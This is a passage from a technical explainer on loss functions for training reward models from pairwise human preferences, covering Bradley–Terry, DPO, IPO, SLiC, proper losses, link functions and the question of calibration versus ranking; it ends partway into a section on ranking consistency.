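# Loss Functions for Preference-Based Reward Models and Their Calibration

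## How is a reward model fitted to pairwise preferences?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number estimating how good people would judge the response to be. Developers use reward models mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers estimate the scoring function from human judgements because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer to an arbitrary request. Most of these judgements are comparisons in which a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one.

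Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of short video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and fitted a reward function to their choices. They found that in some domains people could compare clips more easily than score them. OpenAI later used the same method to train InstructGPT, an instruction-following version of its language model GPT-3. According to *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), the two-response comparison still underlies much of reward learning for language models and agents.

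To fit the network, developers choose a loss function, a formula that measures how much the network's scores disagree with the human choices. Training then adjusts the network to minimize this loss. The choice of loss affects what the scores mean and whether they can be converted into probabilities.

### The data

Each preference record consists of a prompt, two responses and a label showing which response the rater chose. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and are worth checking. The rater preferred the second answer. The label doesn't record why the rater preferred it or how strongly.

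Teams differ in how they turn human judgements into training data. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), the AI company Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with a model and choose between two replies at each turn. The crowdworkers could also indicate how strong each preference was, but the researchers discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. Christiano and colleagues kept ties, recording them as half a vote for each clip, and discarded only the pairs that a rater could not compare. For InstructGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022), labelers ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. Pairs from one ranking are strongly correlated, and when the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset,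 the reward model overfitted after a single pass. The team therefore kept all the pairs from a prompt in the same training batch.

Two raters may disagree about a pair of responses, and one rater may choose differently on another day. Each pair therefore has a preference probability η, the true probability that a rater drawn from the population prefers the first response to the second. A label is like one toss of a coin that lands heads with probability η. If a team discards weak preferences, the model estimates a somewhat different quantity, namely how often raters choose the first response when they have a clear preference.

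### From scores to probabilities

Developers usually start with a pretrained language model and replace its final layer, which predicts the next word, with a linear layer that has a single output. They usually take this output at the last token of the response and use it as the score. The network scores each response separately, and the score gap, Δ, is the score of the first response minus the score of the second.

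Turning Δ into a probability requires an assumption about how people choose. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item i a positive strength pᵢ and sets the probability that i beats j at pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes each strength as the exponential of a score, pᵢ = exp(rᵢ), and divides the numerator and denominator by exp(rᵢ):

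P(i beats j) = exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ))) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at z = 0. The Bradley–Terry assumption is that η equals σ of the difference between two true scores. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, and a score gap of one unit corresponds to about 174 Elo points in the conversion that Bai and colleagues use. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) reviews several of the many ways to derive the formula. One assumes that raters perceive quality with random errors whose differences follow a logistic distribution.

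Reward modelling extends the Bradley-Terry model beyond its original use. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast it with a public arena in which people had compared 130 chatbots more than 1.7 million times, enough to estimate each chatbot's strength directly. In a typical preference dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, and the reward model must also score responses that no rater has seen. A separate strength for each response therefore cannot be estimated, so the network computes scores from features that responses share.

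### The loss

Suppose the first response won. The model gave this outcome the probability σ(Δ). If the second response won, the model gave that outcome 1 − σ(Δ), which equals σ(−Δ). Maximum likelihood, the standard statistical method for fitting a probability model, picks the network weights that make the whole set of observed labels most probable. Treating the labels as independent, one multiplies their probabilities together. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns maximisation into minimisation. What remains for each pair is the Bradley–Terry loss:

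loss = −log σ(Δ) if the first response won, and −log σ(−Δ) if it lost.

Papers usually list the winner first, so that −log σ(Δ) covers every pair. Some write the same quantity as log(1 + exp(−Δ)).

If a reward model gives two responses scores of 1.2 and 0.4, the gap is 0.8 and the predicted probability that the first is preferred is σ(0.8) ≈ 0.69. The loss is −log 0.69 ≈ 0.37 if the first response is preferred and −log 0.31 ≈ 1.17 if it is not.

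| Score gap Δ | Predicted probability that the first response wins | Loss if it won | Loss if it lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 1.17 |
| 1.6 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 1.78 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 4.02 |

The two losses in a row always differ by exactly Δ, so the cost of a confident mistake grows roughly in line with the gap, while the reward for a confident success soon levels off. The slope of the loss explains how training reaches a finite gap. On a pair that the first response won, each step of training pushes Δ up with a force of 1 − σ(Δ), the probability the model had placed on the other outcome. On a pair that it lost, the force is σ(Δ), downwards. If 69 of 100 raters choose the first response, the upward push at Δ = 0.8 is 69 × 0.31 and the downward push is 31 × 0.69. They cancel, and the model's probability rests at the true 0.69. (Statisticians call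 a loss on probabilities with this resting point proper.)

The logarithm is essential because, as Lambert points out, maximising the average probability of the labels is a different objective from maximising their average log-probability. For the pair with a 69 to 31 split, the average probability keeps rising as Δ grows, so the best gap would be infinite. The model would then rank the pair correctly but predict a probability of 1 instead of 0.69.

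This is logistic regression, the textbook method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Let φ₁ and φ₂ be the features of the two responses, which are lists of numbers computed by the language model (4,096 per response in the open model LLaMA 7B), and let w be the weights of the final linear layer. Then Δ = w·φ₁ − w·φ₂ = w·(φ₁ − φ₂). Liu and colleagues note that if the features are fixed, fitting w is a logistic regression of the rater's choice on the difference in features. The regression has no intercept, because swapping the two responses must turn a probability of 0.69 into 0.31. In practice developers train the whole network, so the features change too, but the loss is the same.

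### Only gaps have meaning

Adding 100 to both scores in the example gives 101.2 and 100.4. The gap is still 0.8, so the probability and loss do not change. The same holds for any constant c, because (r₁ + c) − (r₂ + c) = r₁ − r₂. The constant can even differ between prompts, because each comparison is between two responses to the same prompt. The labels therefore cannot fix the absolute level of the scores. Bai and colleagues call the scores "not directly meaningful" for this reason and work with differences. Developers who need a fixed level set one by convention. The InstructGPT team, for example, shifted its scores so that responses written by its labelers averaged zero.

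A score of 3 for a poem and 1 for a piece of code therefore do not show that the poem is the better response. Because one network scores every prompt, its shared features link the score levels of different prompts to some degree, but according to *ResponseRank* (2025), the comparison is meaningful only between items or features connected by similar training comparisons.

Doubling both scores, from 1.2 and 0.4 to 2.4 and 0.8, keeps their order but raises the gap from 0.8 to 1.6 and the predicted probability that people prefer the higher-scored response from 0.69 to 0.83. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the size of the gap predicts how often people will prefer that response, so preference labels can show that the gap is wrong even when the order is right.

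### Direct preference optimisation

The freedom to shift scores makes it possible to dispense with a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, trains the language model itself on the pairs. The derivation starts from the usual goal of RLHF. The language model, or policy π, should earn a high reward r while staying close to a fixed reference model π_ref, typically its own earlier version. A number β sets the price of moving away, with distance measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For a prompt x and a response y, this goal has an exact solution:

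π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The term Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both responses and cancels from the gap, just as the added 100 did. The loss is still the Bradley–Terry loss −log σ(Δ), but the score is now β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for the response and the reference model's. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has made the winning response e⁵ (about 148) times as probable as it was under the reference model and the losing one e⁻³ (about 1/20) times as probable. The gap is 0.1 × (5 − (−3)) = 0.8, and the loss is again 0.37.

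Rafailov and colleagues also prove that the substitution loses no generality in principle. Under mild assumptions, every reward function is equivalent, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt, to one that some policy expresses in this form. Liu and colleagues stress that DPO inherits the original loss's assumptions that a single number captures a response's value and that the logistic function converts score gaps into choice probabilities. Results about −log σ(Δ) therefore apply to DPO too, provided they allow for the different family of scores that a policy can express.

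### Ordering pairs and predicting probabilities

A loss can aim to recover the correct order of responses or the correct preference probabilities. The order is enough for a developer who generates sixteen responses and keeps the one with the highest score, but a developer who wants to know how often users will prefer one response to another needs the probabilities. Sun and colleagues argue that the correct order is enough for many uses, since any increasing transformation of the true reward has the same best response, and they describe calibrated probabilities as "a potentially harder problem". Correct probabilities also give the correct order, because the first response is the more popular one exactly when η exceeds one half, but as the doubled scores showed, a model can have the correct order and the wrong probabilities.

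The natural measure for the first aim is the ranking error, the probability that the model orders a pair differently from the rater's label. Even a perfect model has some ranking error: on a pair with η = 0.69, it disagrees with 31% of raters. The ranking error counts each pair as 0 or 1 depending on the sign of Δ, so it doesn't change when a gap falls from 0.8 to 0.7. Gradient methods therefore can't minimise it directly, because they improve a network by following the slope of the loss. The Bradley–Terry loss rises from 0.37 to 0.40 over the same step. It is a surrogate loss, one that is easy to minimise and stands in for the error of interest. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) observe in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* that many classification methods minimise a convex, or bowl-shaped, surrogate to make computation efficient, and that this substitution has statistical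 consequences.

### Two meanings of "calibrated"

Let η be the fraction of raters who prefer the first response. A surrogate loss is classification-calibrated if, for every pair with η different from one half, the reward gap that minimises its expected value has the right sign, positive when most raters prefer the first response and negative when most prefer the second. The Bradley–Terry loss meets this condition because its best gap is log(η / (1 − η)), which is positive exactly when η is above one half. The term "calibrated" can mislead here, because it describes the loss formula and can be checked without data or a trained network.

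A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, among all pairs where it gives the first response a 0.69 probability of being preferred, raters choose that response 69% of the time. Checking whether a network is calibrated on a given population of pairs requires labels from that population.

Minimizing a calibrated loss does not guarantee a calibrated model. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a one-feature example that also applies to preferences. Let x be the difference between two responses in that feature. Wins and losses for the first response are equally common, and x is spread evenly between −1 and 3 when it wins and between −3 and 1 when it loses. The true probability of a win is therefore 0 when x is below −1, one half between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression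 fits a smooth curve, σ(wx), to these steps, and the loss is lowest when w is about 1.45. Where x is about 0.76, the fitted model gives the first response a 75% chance of winning, but the true probability is 50%. More data would not help, because the best reward gap for each pair gives the true probability, but no value of w produces the best gap for every pair.

A calibrated reward model can still rank responses poorly. If it gives every response the same score, it predicts a 0.5 probability that the first response in any pair is preferred. These predictions are perfectly calibrated as long as the responses in each pair appear in random order, but they are useless for choosing between them.

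Deep networks can represent a much wider range of functions than σ(wx), and Błasiok and colleagues argue that this flexibility helps explain why many recent networks are well calibrated after ordinary training. They also note that earlier image classifiers, trained on small datasets until they fitted the data almost perfectly, were poorly calibrated despite using the same kind of loss.

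## Which losses make the model report true preference probabilities?

Unlike the average-probability objective, the Bradley–Terry loss is proper, meaning that training on it leads the model to predict the true preference probability. Statisticians first studied properness for forecasts stated as probabilities, such as a 70% chance of rain. The theory also applies to reward models once the difference between two responses' scores is converted into a probability.

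### Proper losses

Suppose a model outputs a probability p that a rater will prefer the first response. A loss on probabilities consists of two functions: ℓ₁(p), the cost when the rater prefers the first response, and ℓ₀(p), the cost when the rater prefers the second. Averaged over raters, the expected loss is

L(η, p) = η ℓ₁(p) + (1 − η) ℓ₀(p).

A loss is proper if, for every η, the prediction p = η gives the lowest expected loss. It is strictly proper if no other prediction does equally well. The log loss, with penalties −log p and −log(1 − p), is strictly proper. So is the squared error, or Brier score, with penalties (1 − p)² and p².

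The absolute error, with losses 1 − p and p, isn't proper. It is the average-probability objective with its sign reversed. Its expected value, η + (1 − 2η)p, is linear in p and lowest at p = 1 whenever η exceeds one half.

The ranking error falls between these cases because it depends only on whether p is above or below one half. For a pair with η = 0.69, predicting the true probability minimises the expected loss, but so does predicting 0.51 or 0.99. The ranking error is therefore proper but not strictly proper, and minimising it identifies only which response is more popular.

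### Savage's theorem

Even a model that reports η exactly has a positive expected loss when raters disagree. Let H(η) be the lowest expected loss attainable on a pair. For the squared error, H(η) = η(1 − η), and for the log loss it is the entropy −η log η − (1 − η) log(1 − η). Both are zero when raters are unanimous and largest when they are evenly split.

The arch shape of H follows from its definition. For a fixed prediction p, the expected loss L(η, p) is a straight line in η, running from ℓ₀(p) at η = 0 to ℓ₁(p) at η = 1. H is the lower edge of the lines for all predictions. A lower edge of straight lines can only bend downwards, so H is concave. If the loss is proper, the line for p touches H at η = p and never drops below H, so it is the tangent to H at that point.

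The statistician Leonard Savage published the general result in 1971. As Agarwal (2012), in *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses*, restates it, a loss is proper exactly when its expected value has the tangent form

L(η, p) = H(p) + (η − p) H′(p),

where H′ is the slope of H. (The theorem assumes that both costs are finite, except perhaps for a prediction of certainty that turns out wrong.) Agarwal also proves that the loss is strictly proper exactly when H is strictly concave, meaning that it has no straight stretches. On a straight stretch, several predictions would share one tangent and the loss could not tell them apart.

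The theorem also works in reverse, so you can build a proper loss from any concave function H. The heights of its tangent at p, read at 1 and 0, are the two losses: ℓ₁(p) = H(p) + (1 − p)H′(p) and ℓ₀(p) = H(p) − pH′(p). For example, H(p) = p(1 − p) has slope 1 − 2p, and the formulas give (1 − p)² and p², the squared error. There are as many proper losses as concave curves, up to some technical conditions at the ends.

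The regret of a prediction is its expected loss minus the lowest attainable. In the picture it is the vertical distance at η between the tangent drawn at p and the curve:

regret = H(p) + (η − p) H′(p) − H(η).

This quantity is the Bregman divergence generated by the convex function −H. For the squared error it equals (η − p)², and for the log loss it equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted probabilities.

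Suppose that η is 0.7 and the model predicts 0.9. The expected log loss is 0.7 × 0.105 + 0.3 × 2.303 ≈ 0.765. Predicting 0.7 would give 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.3 × 1.204 ≈ 0.611, so the regret is about 0.154. The expected squared error is 0.25, compared with 0.21 for the accurate prediction, so the regret is 0.04. These two regrets are on different scales, so comparing how each changes is more informative. If the model predicts 0.99 instead of 0.9, the regret under the squared error roughly doubles, to 0.084, while the regret under the log loss rises fivefold, to 0.78.

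### Weight functions

Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Composite Binary Losses*, distinguish proper losses by a weight function, w(c) = −H″(c), which measures how sharply H bends at each probability c. The weights can be understood through a developer who will switch from the second response to the first only if the probability that users prefer the first is at least c. The developer's loss is c for switching wrongly and 1 − c for wrongly keeping the second response. Up to an added constant for each outcome, every proper loss is a weighted sum of these decision losses over all thresholds c between 0 and 1, with w(c) as the weight.

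A prediction of 0.9 in place of 0.7 leads to a wrong decision only for thresholds between the two numbers, and at each of those the expected cost of the mistake is c − 0.7. Adding up over thresholds gives the regret again, in the form

regret = ∫ (c − η) w(c) dc, taken from η to p.

The squared error, with losses (1 − p)² and p², has a weight of 2 everywhere, and the integral from 0.7 to 0.9 is 0.04, as before. An error of 0.2 therefore has the same regret wherever it occurs. The log loss has a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)), which is 4 at c = 0.5 and about 101 at c = 0.99, so the regret for the same error varies. It is 0.087 when the true probability is 0.5 and the prediction is 0.7, but 0.154 when the true probability is 0.7 and the prediction is 0.9.

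The ranking error has all its weight at c = 0.5 and none elsewhere. This gives a compact way to relate properness to classification calibration, which asks only that the best prediction fall on the right side of one half. Reid and Williamson show that a proper loss secures the right side of a threshold c exactly when its weight there is not zero, and that a loss secures the right side of every threshold exactly when it is strictly proper. Correct probabilities thus amount to correct decisions at all thresholds, and the correct order to correct decisions at one. (Whether a loss that is close to its optimum also gives a nearly correct ranking is the subject of the next section.)

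If a model can match η on every pair, the weights don't affect where training ends up, because every strictly proper loss has the same optimum. They matter when the model can't match η everywhere, as with the one-feature logistic regression described earlier. A loss with heavy weight near 0 and 1 then favours accuracy on pairs where almost all raters agree, while another loss might weight all probabilities equally.

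### From a score gap to a probability

A reward model yields a score gap Δ, which can be any number, not a probability p. A link function is an increasing function that turns a probability into a score gap, and its inverse turns the gap back into a probability. A loss on Δ is a proper composite loss if it equals a proper loss applied to the probability given by the inverse link. For example, the Bradley–Terry loss is the log loss applied to σ(Δ).

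Most losses for preference data treat the two responses symmetrically. They cost φ(Δ) when the first response wins and φ(−Δ) when it loses, for a single function φ. This form leaves no freedom in choosing the link, because the loss itself determines where the gap settles for each η. The expected loss on a pair is

η φ(Δ) + (1 − η) φ(−Δ).

At the minimum its slope with respect to Δ is zero. Differentiating the second term brings out a minus sign, so

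η φ′(Δ) − (1 − η) φ′(−Δ) = 0.

Collecting the terms in η gives η(φ′(Δ) + φ′(−Δ)) = φ′(−Δ), and therefore

η = φ′(−Δ) / (φ′(Δ) + φ′(−Δ)).

This is the inverse link. Reid and Williamson derive the same formula and warn that any other way of converting the scores to probabilities is therefore inconsistent with the loss.

For the logistic loss, φ(Δ) = log(1 + exp(−Δ)), the slopes are φ′(Δ) = −σ(−Δ) and φ′(−Δ) = −σ(Δ). They add up to −1, so η = σ(Δ). For the exponential loss, φ(Δ) = exp(−Δ), the formula gives η = exp(Δ) / (exp(Δ) + exp(−Δ)), which simplifies to 1 / (1 + exp(−2Δ)) = σ(2Δ). For the squared loss, φ(Δ) = (1 − Δ)², the slopes at Δ and −Δ are −2(1 − Δ) and −2(1 + Δ). They add up to −4, so η = (1 + Δ)/2. This is a probability only when Δ is between −1 and 1, and Agarwal notes that users of the loss clip Δ to this range.

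The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − Δ), comes from support vector machines, an older family of classifiers. When Δ is between −1 and 1, the slope is −1 at both Δ and −Δ, so the formula returns one half for every gap in that interval. The expected loss there is 1 + (1 − 2η)Δ, which is a straight line in Δ. If η is above one half, the expected loss falls until Δ reaches 1, then rises again unless raters are unanimous. The best gap is therefore 1 whether 51% or 99% of raters prefer the first response. The gap has the right sign, but the percentage can't be recovered from it. In Savage's picture, the lowest expected hinge loss is a tent, 2 min(η, 1 − η), and the percentage is lost because the tent's two sides are straight.

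Reid and Williamson reach the same conclusion using a family of smooth curves that approximate the hinge. Each curve has a usable inverse link, but the link flattens as the curve gets closer to the hinge. With their sharpness parameter at 10, a gap of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of only 0.502, so a tiny error in the gap would make the probability estimate unreliable.

All four losses could train a reward model, and three are also used in methods that train the language model directly. In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) treat each of these methods as a choice of φ, applied to the reward gap implied by the policy and the reference model. DPO uses the logistic loss, identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses the squared loss, and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) uses the hinge loss. Tang, Guo and colleagues found no existing method that used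 the exponential loss.

| Loss | φ(Δ) | Best gap for a given η | Probability from a gap Δ | Probability when Δ = 0.8 | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + exp(−Δ)) | log(η/(1 − η)) | σ(Δ) | 0.69 | DPO |
| Exponential | exp(−Δ) | ½ log(η/(1 − η)) | σ(2Δ) | 0.83 | none |
| Squared | (1 − Δ)² | 2η − 1 | (1 + Δ)/2, for Δ from −1 to 1 | 0.90 | IPO |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − Δ) | 1 if η > ½, −1 if η < ½ | none: one half throughout −1 to 1 | not recoverable | SLiC |

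A gap of 0.8 can thus mean anything from 69% to 90% agreement among raters, depending on the training loss. Training with the squared loss and then converting gaps to probabilities with σ would give 0.69 for a pair on which 90% of raters agree. Even for a unanimous pair, the best gap under the squared loss is 1, and σ(1) is only 0.73. The model would look badly underconfident even though training had found the right gap.

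### The squared loss in IPO

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, introduced IPO because the logistic link makes the best gap, log(η/(1 − η)), grow without limit as raters approach full agreement (η → 1). In DPO, an infinite gap means that the policy gives the losing response zero probability, however large the penalty β for moving away from the reference model.

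Labels are often nearly unanimous even when opinion is divided. If η is 0.8 and three raters label the pair, all three choose the first response about half the time. With one label per pair, the observed frequency is always 0 or 1. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that ordinary RLHF is less affected because developers regularise the separate reward model, which in practice keeps its scores finite. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

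Their remedy replaces the reward in the policy's objective with the probability that raters prefer its responses to those of the policy that generated the data. The objective keeps the usual penalty of β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The resulting loss on each pair is (h − 1/(2β))², where h, the log-ratio gap, is DPO's score gap divided by β. Substituting Δ = 2βh gives a constant times (1 − Δ)², which is the squared loss in the table. With β = 0.1, the best log-ratio gap for a unanimous pair is 5, whereas DPO has no finite best gap.

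The formulas in the table apply to one pair at a time. But a reward model assigns one score to each response, so the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. Whether a model can reach the best gap on all three pairs depends on the loss. Suppose the Bradley–Terry model holds and the true scores of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. Raters then prefer A to B 73% of the time, B to C 73% and A to C 88%. The best gaps under the logistic loss are 1, 1 and 2. Because 1 + 1 = 2, the model can reach all three gaps and recover all three probabilities.

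Under the squared loss, the best gaps are 0.46, 0.46 and 0.76. The first two don't sum to the third, so training on equal numbers of each pair gives compromise gaps of 0.41, 0.41 and 0.82. The correct inverse link converts these to probabilities of 0.70, 0.70 and 0.91. More labels would not remove the error, even though the squared loss is strictly proper.

Tang and colleagues point out that the score minimizing the squared loss for a response is its average win rate, up to a constant shift and, for some versions of the loss, a change of scale. The average win rate is the probability that raters prefer the response to one drawn at random from the same source. This result holds whatever structure the preferences have. *Cal-DPO* lists not requiring the Bradley–Terry model as a potential advantage of IPO and SLiC.

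The comparison in *Cal-DPO* (2024) needs qualifying, because without that assumption the squared loss yields average win rates rather than the preference probability of each pair, and the hinge loss yields neither. Similarly, the logistic loss recovers every η only if the log-odds of the pairs add up, which is the Bradley–Terry assumption. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) notes that real preferences may lack this structure and works out when they have it.

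### The hinge in SLiC

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, applied sequence likelihood calibration to human preferences. *3D-Properties* (2024) gives the loss as two terms. The first is zero once the log-probability of the winning response exceeds that of the losing one by a chosen margin, and it grows linearly below that margin. The second raises the probability of the winning response. "Calibration" here refers to adjusting the likelihoods of whole responses, and it doesn't imply that the model's predictions match observed frequencies.

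A loss that doesn't preserve preference probabilities can still train a good policy. In summarising Reddit posts, Zhao and colleagues found that SLiC-HF clearly improved on supervised fine-tuning and was competitive with RLHF. Tang and colleagues compared several losses on tasks that included summarisation, and found similar performance once they had tuned β for each loss. These results suggest that, for a developer who wants only a better policy, the choice among these losses matters less than the tuning. Both experiments measured the quality of the text the policies wrote, so they don't show whether preference probabilities can be recovered from the scores.

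### Choosing the loss and the choice model separately

DPO combines a loss with an assumption about how people choose, and most of its variants change one while keeping the other. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Foundations for Preference Optimization*, work out how far both can change. They split DPO into three steps, which turn a policy into rewards, turn a reward gap into a choice probability, and apply a loss to that probability. The log loss determines all three. Its regret is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that keeps the policy near the reference model, its link gives σ, and the two together give the Bradley–Terry loss.

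For the first step, Zhou and colleagues replace the Kullback–Leibler divergence with the regret of any proper loss on the probabilities of responses. They argue that if a developer trains a policy and then begins a second round from it, the penalty for moving away should be lowest at that starting policy. A proper loss guarantees this because its expected value is lowest at the true distribution. The normalising term, which is β log Z(x) in DPO, still cancels from the reward gap.

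With more than two possible responses, the log loss is the only proper loss whose value for a response depends only on that response's probability. Any other proper loss may require the probabilities of all possible responses, which nobody can compute for text. Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by summing two-outcome losses, one for each response. If those are log losses, the reward depends on the log-odds of a response, log(π/(1 − π)), instead of log π. They identify this design in ORPO, an existing variant of DPO.

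The second step replaces the Bradley–Terry model with a wider theory of choice, in which a rater may decline to choose. The theory rests on axioms about how preferences fit together. The central one, monotonicity, concerns two chains of three responses. Suppose raters prefer A to B at least as often as D to E, and B to C at least as often as E to F. Then they must prefer A to C at least as often as D to F. Other axioms limit where abstention can occur; for instance, nobody abstains between two copies of the same response. From these axioms Zhou and colleagues prove that each response has a utility u and that

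P(first preferred to second) = F(u₁ − u₂)

for some strictly increasing function F with F(z) + F(−z) ≤ 1. Any shortfall from 1 is the probability of abstaining. For example, F(z) might be 0.6 and F(−z) 0.3, with one rater in ten declining to choose. The Bradley–Terry model is the case where F is σ and nobody abstains. Abstention here means that a rater finds two particular responses hard to compare, which is different from rejecting both as too poor. A dataset that records only winners and losers would show the first response winning two thirds of the time in this example, so it can't reveal the 0.6 unless someone also records the abstentions.

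The third step contains their main theorem. For any loss φ that strictly decreases as the gap grows, and any strictly increasing F that turns gaps into probabilities, there is a strictly proper loss whose penalty for a win, applied to the probability F(Δ), equals φ(Δ). The proof constructs this loss by first setting the penalty for a win to ℓ₁(p) = φ(F⁻¹(p)). Properness then determines the penalty for a defeat, ℓ₀, because the probability-weighted slopes of the two penalties must sum to zero at p = η: p ℓ₁′(p) + (1 − p) ℓ₀′(p) = 0. Integrating this equation gives ℓ₀. Since the construction works for every combination of φ and F, Zhou and colleagues conclude that designers of preference losses can choose φ freely and ignore the model of human choice.

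That conclusion goes too far for anyone who wants probabilities. A proper loss has two penalties, one for wins and one for losses. The theorem matches φ to one of them, and properness determines the other, which is usually not φ(−Δ). With the exponential loss and the Bradley–Terry model, for example, the penalty for a win is exp(−Δ), which equals (1 − p)/p when p = σ(Δ). Properness then requires the penalty for a loss to be log(p/(1 − p)), which equals Δ. A model trained with these two penalties would settle at η = σ(Δ).

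Ordinary training on pairs instead applies the same φ to the winner's reward minus the loser's, so the exponential loss is exp(Δ) when the first response loses. The best gap then satisfies η = σ(2Δ), as in the table. For a pair with η = 0.7, the best gap is 0.42, which the Bradley–Terry model would convert to σ(0.42) ≈ 0.60. The ranking is still correct, so mixing losses and choice models does no harm if one needs only the ranking. To recover η, one has to use the inverse link of the loss that was minimised.

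### Losses that are not convex

The theorem requires φ to decrease but not to be convex. Any curvature in φ carries over to the proper loss that the proof constructs. The older theory already included non-convex examples, such as the Savage loss, 1/(1 + exp(Δ))², which Tang and colleagues list among the losses that had no counterpart in preference optimisation. It is the squared error applied to σ(Δ), so it is strictly proper, and the inverse-link formula returns σ(Δ), as it does for the Bradley–Terry loss. However, the Savage loss flattens out when the model is badly wrong. If the first response won but the gap is −5, the gradient of the Savage loss with respect to the gap has a magnitude of about 0.013, compared with 0.993 for the logistic loss.

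That flattening makes the Savage loss less sensitive to mislabelled pairs, but it also makes the model slower to correct real mistakes. A convex loss could not flatten this way. Reid and Williamson prove that, on a single pair, the expected value of any proper composite loss with a smooth, invertible link never rises as the gap moves toward its best value and never falls as it moves past it, so the lack of convexity is harmless there. They add that sums over many pairs can lose this property, so training may stop at a poor local minimum. The case for convexity is weaker for deep networks, because the loss is not convex in their weights even when it is convex in the gap. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a family of losses with a single valley, convex or not, that includes DPO and IPO.

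The theorem of Zhou and colleagues does not cover losses that start to rise again as the gap grows. The squared loss in IPO is one example, because (1 − Δ)² is as large at a gap of 3 as at a gap of −1, even though the model ordered the pair correctly in the first case. Their framework does cover a version that stays at zero once the gap passes the target of 1. It also covers losses with a margin, which shift the gap by a constant and which a later section discusses.

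To test a loss far from the usual ones, Zhou and colleagues modified the exponential loss. Their version equals exp(−Δ) for gaps above log(2/a) and levels off below that point, so the loss on a single pair never exceeds a. They used it to train Gemma 2, an open model with 2 billion parameters, for 200 steps of eight examples each on the UltraFeedback preference dataset. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, then compared its answers with those of a model trained with the plain exponential loss. Averaged over two runs, the model trained with the modified loss won 53.0% of comparisons with a = 3, 54.5% with a = 6 and 44.6% with a = 10. Zhou and colleagues describe the experiment as a toy and not a basis for firm conclusions. They did not compare the modified loss with DPO's logistic loss.

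The experiment shows that a non-convex loss can train a usable policy, but it didn't test predicted probabilities, which the inverse-link formula caps. For all gaps larger than log(a/2), the formula gives the same probability, a²/(a² + 4), which is 0.69 for a = 3, 0.90 for a = 6 and 0.96 for a = 10. On any pair where agreement among raters exceeds this cap, the expected loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so the model can't distinguish a strong majority from unanimity.

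## Does a low loss guarantee that responses are ranked correctly?

A strictly proper loss is lowest at the true preference probability, but training rarely reaches that minimum. Developers stop after a limited number of steps, and a network may not be able to produce the best reward gap for every pair of responses. How well a reward model ranks responses therefore depends on what a nearly minimal loss implies about their order.

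The ranking regret of a model is its ranking error minus the lowest ranking error that any model could attain. On a pair with η = 0.7, the correct order disagrees with 30% of raters and the wrong order with 70%, so the wrong order has a regret of 0.4. For any pair, the regret of the wrong order is |2η − 1|. The surrogate regret is the model's training loss minus the lowest training loss that any model could attain. A loss is consistent if the ranking regret goes to zero whenever the surrogate regret does.

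### Models that can choose every gap freely

Bartlett and colleagues answered this question for ordinary classification, where a model sorts single inputs into two classes. Their results carry over to preferences if each pair of responses counts as one input and the rater's choice as its class. Bartlett and colleagues assume that the model can give any input any output, so the gap on one pair doesn't restrict the gap on another.

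For each η, they compare H(η), the lowest expected loss over all gaps, with H⁻(η), the lowest expected loss among gaps that are zero or have the wrong sign. The loss is classification-calibrated if H⁻(η) is larger than H(η) for every η other than one half. For example, on a pair with η = 0.7, the lowest expected logistic loss is 0.611. If the gap must be zero or negative, the lowest is log 2 ≈ 0.693, at a gap of zero. A model that gets this pair wrong therefore has a surrogate regret of at least 0.082.

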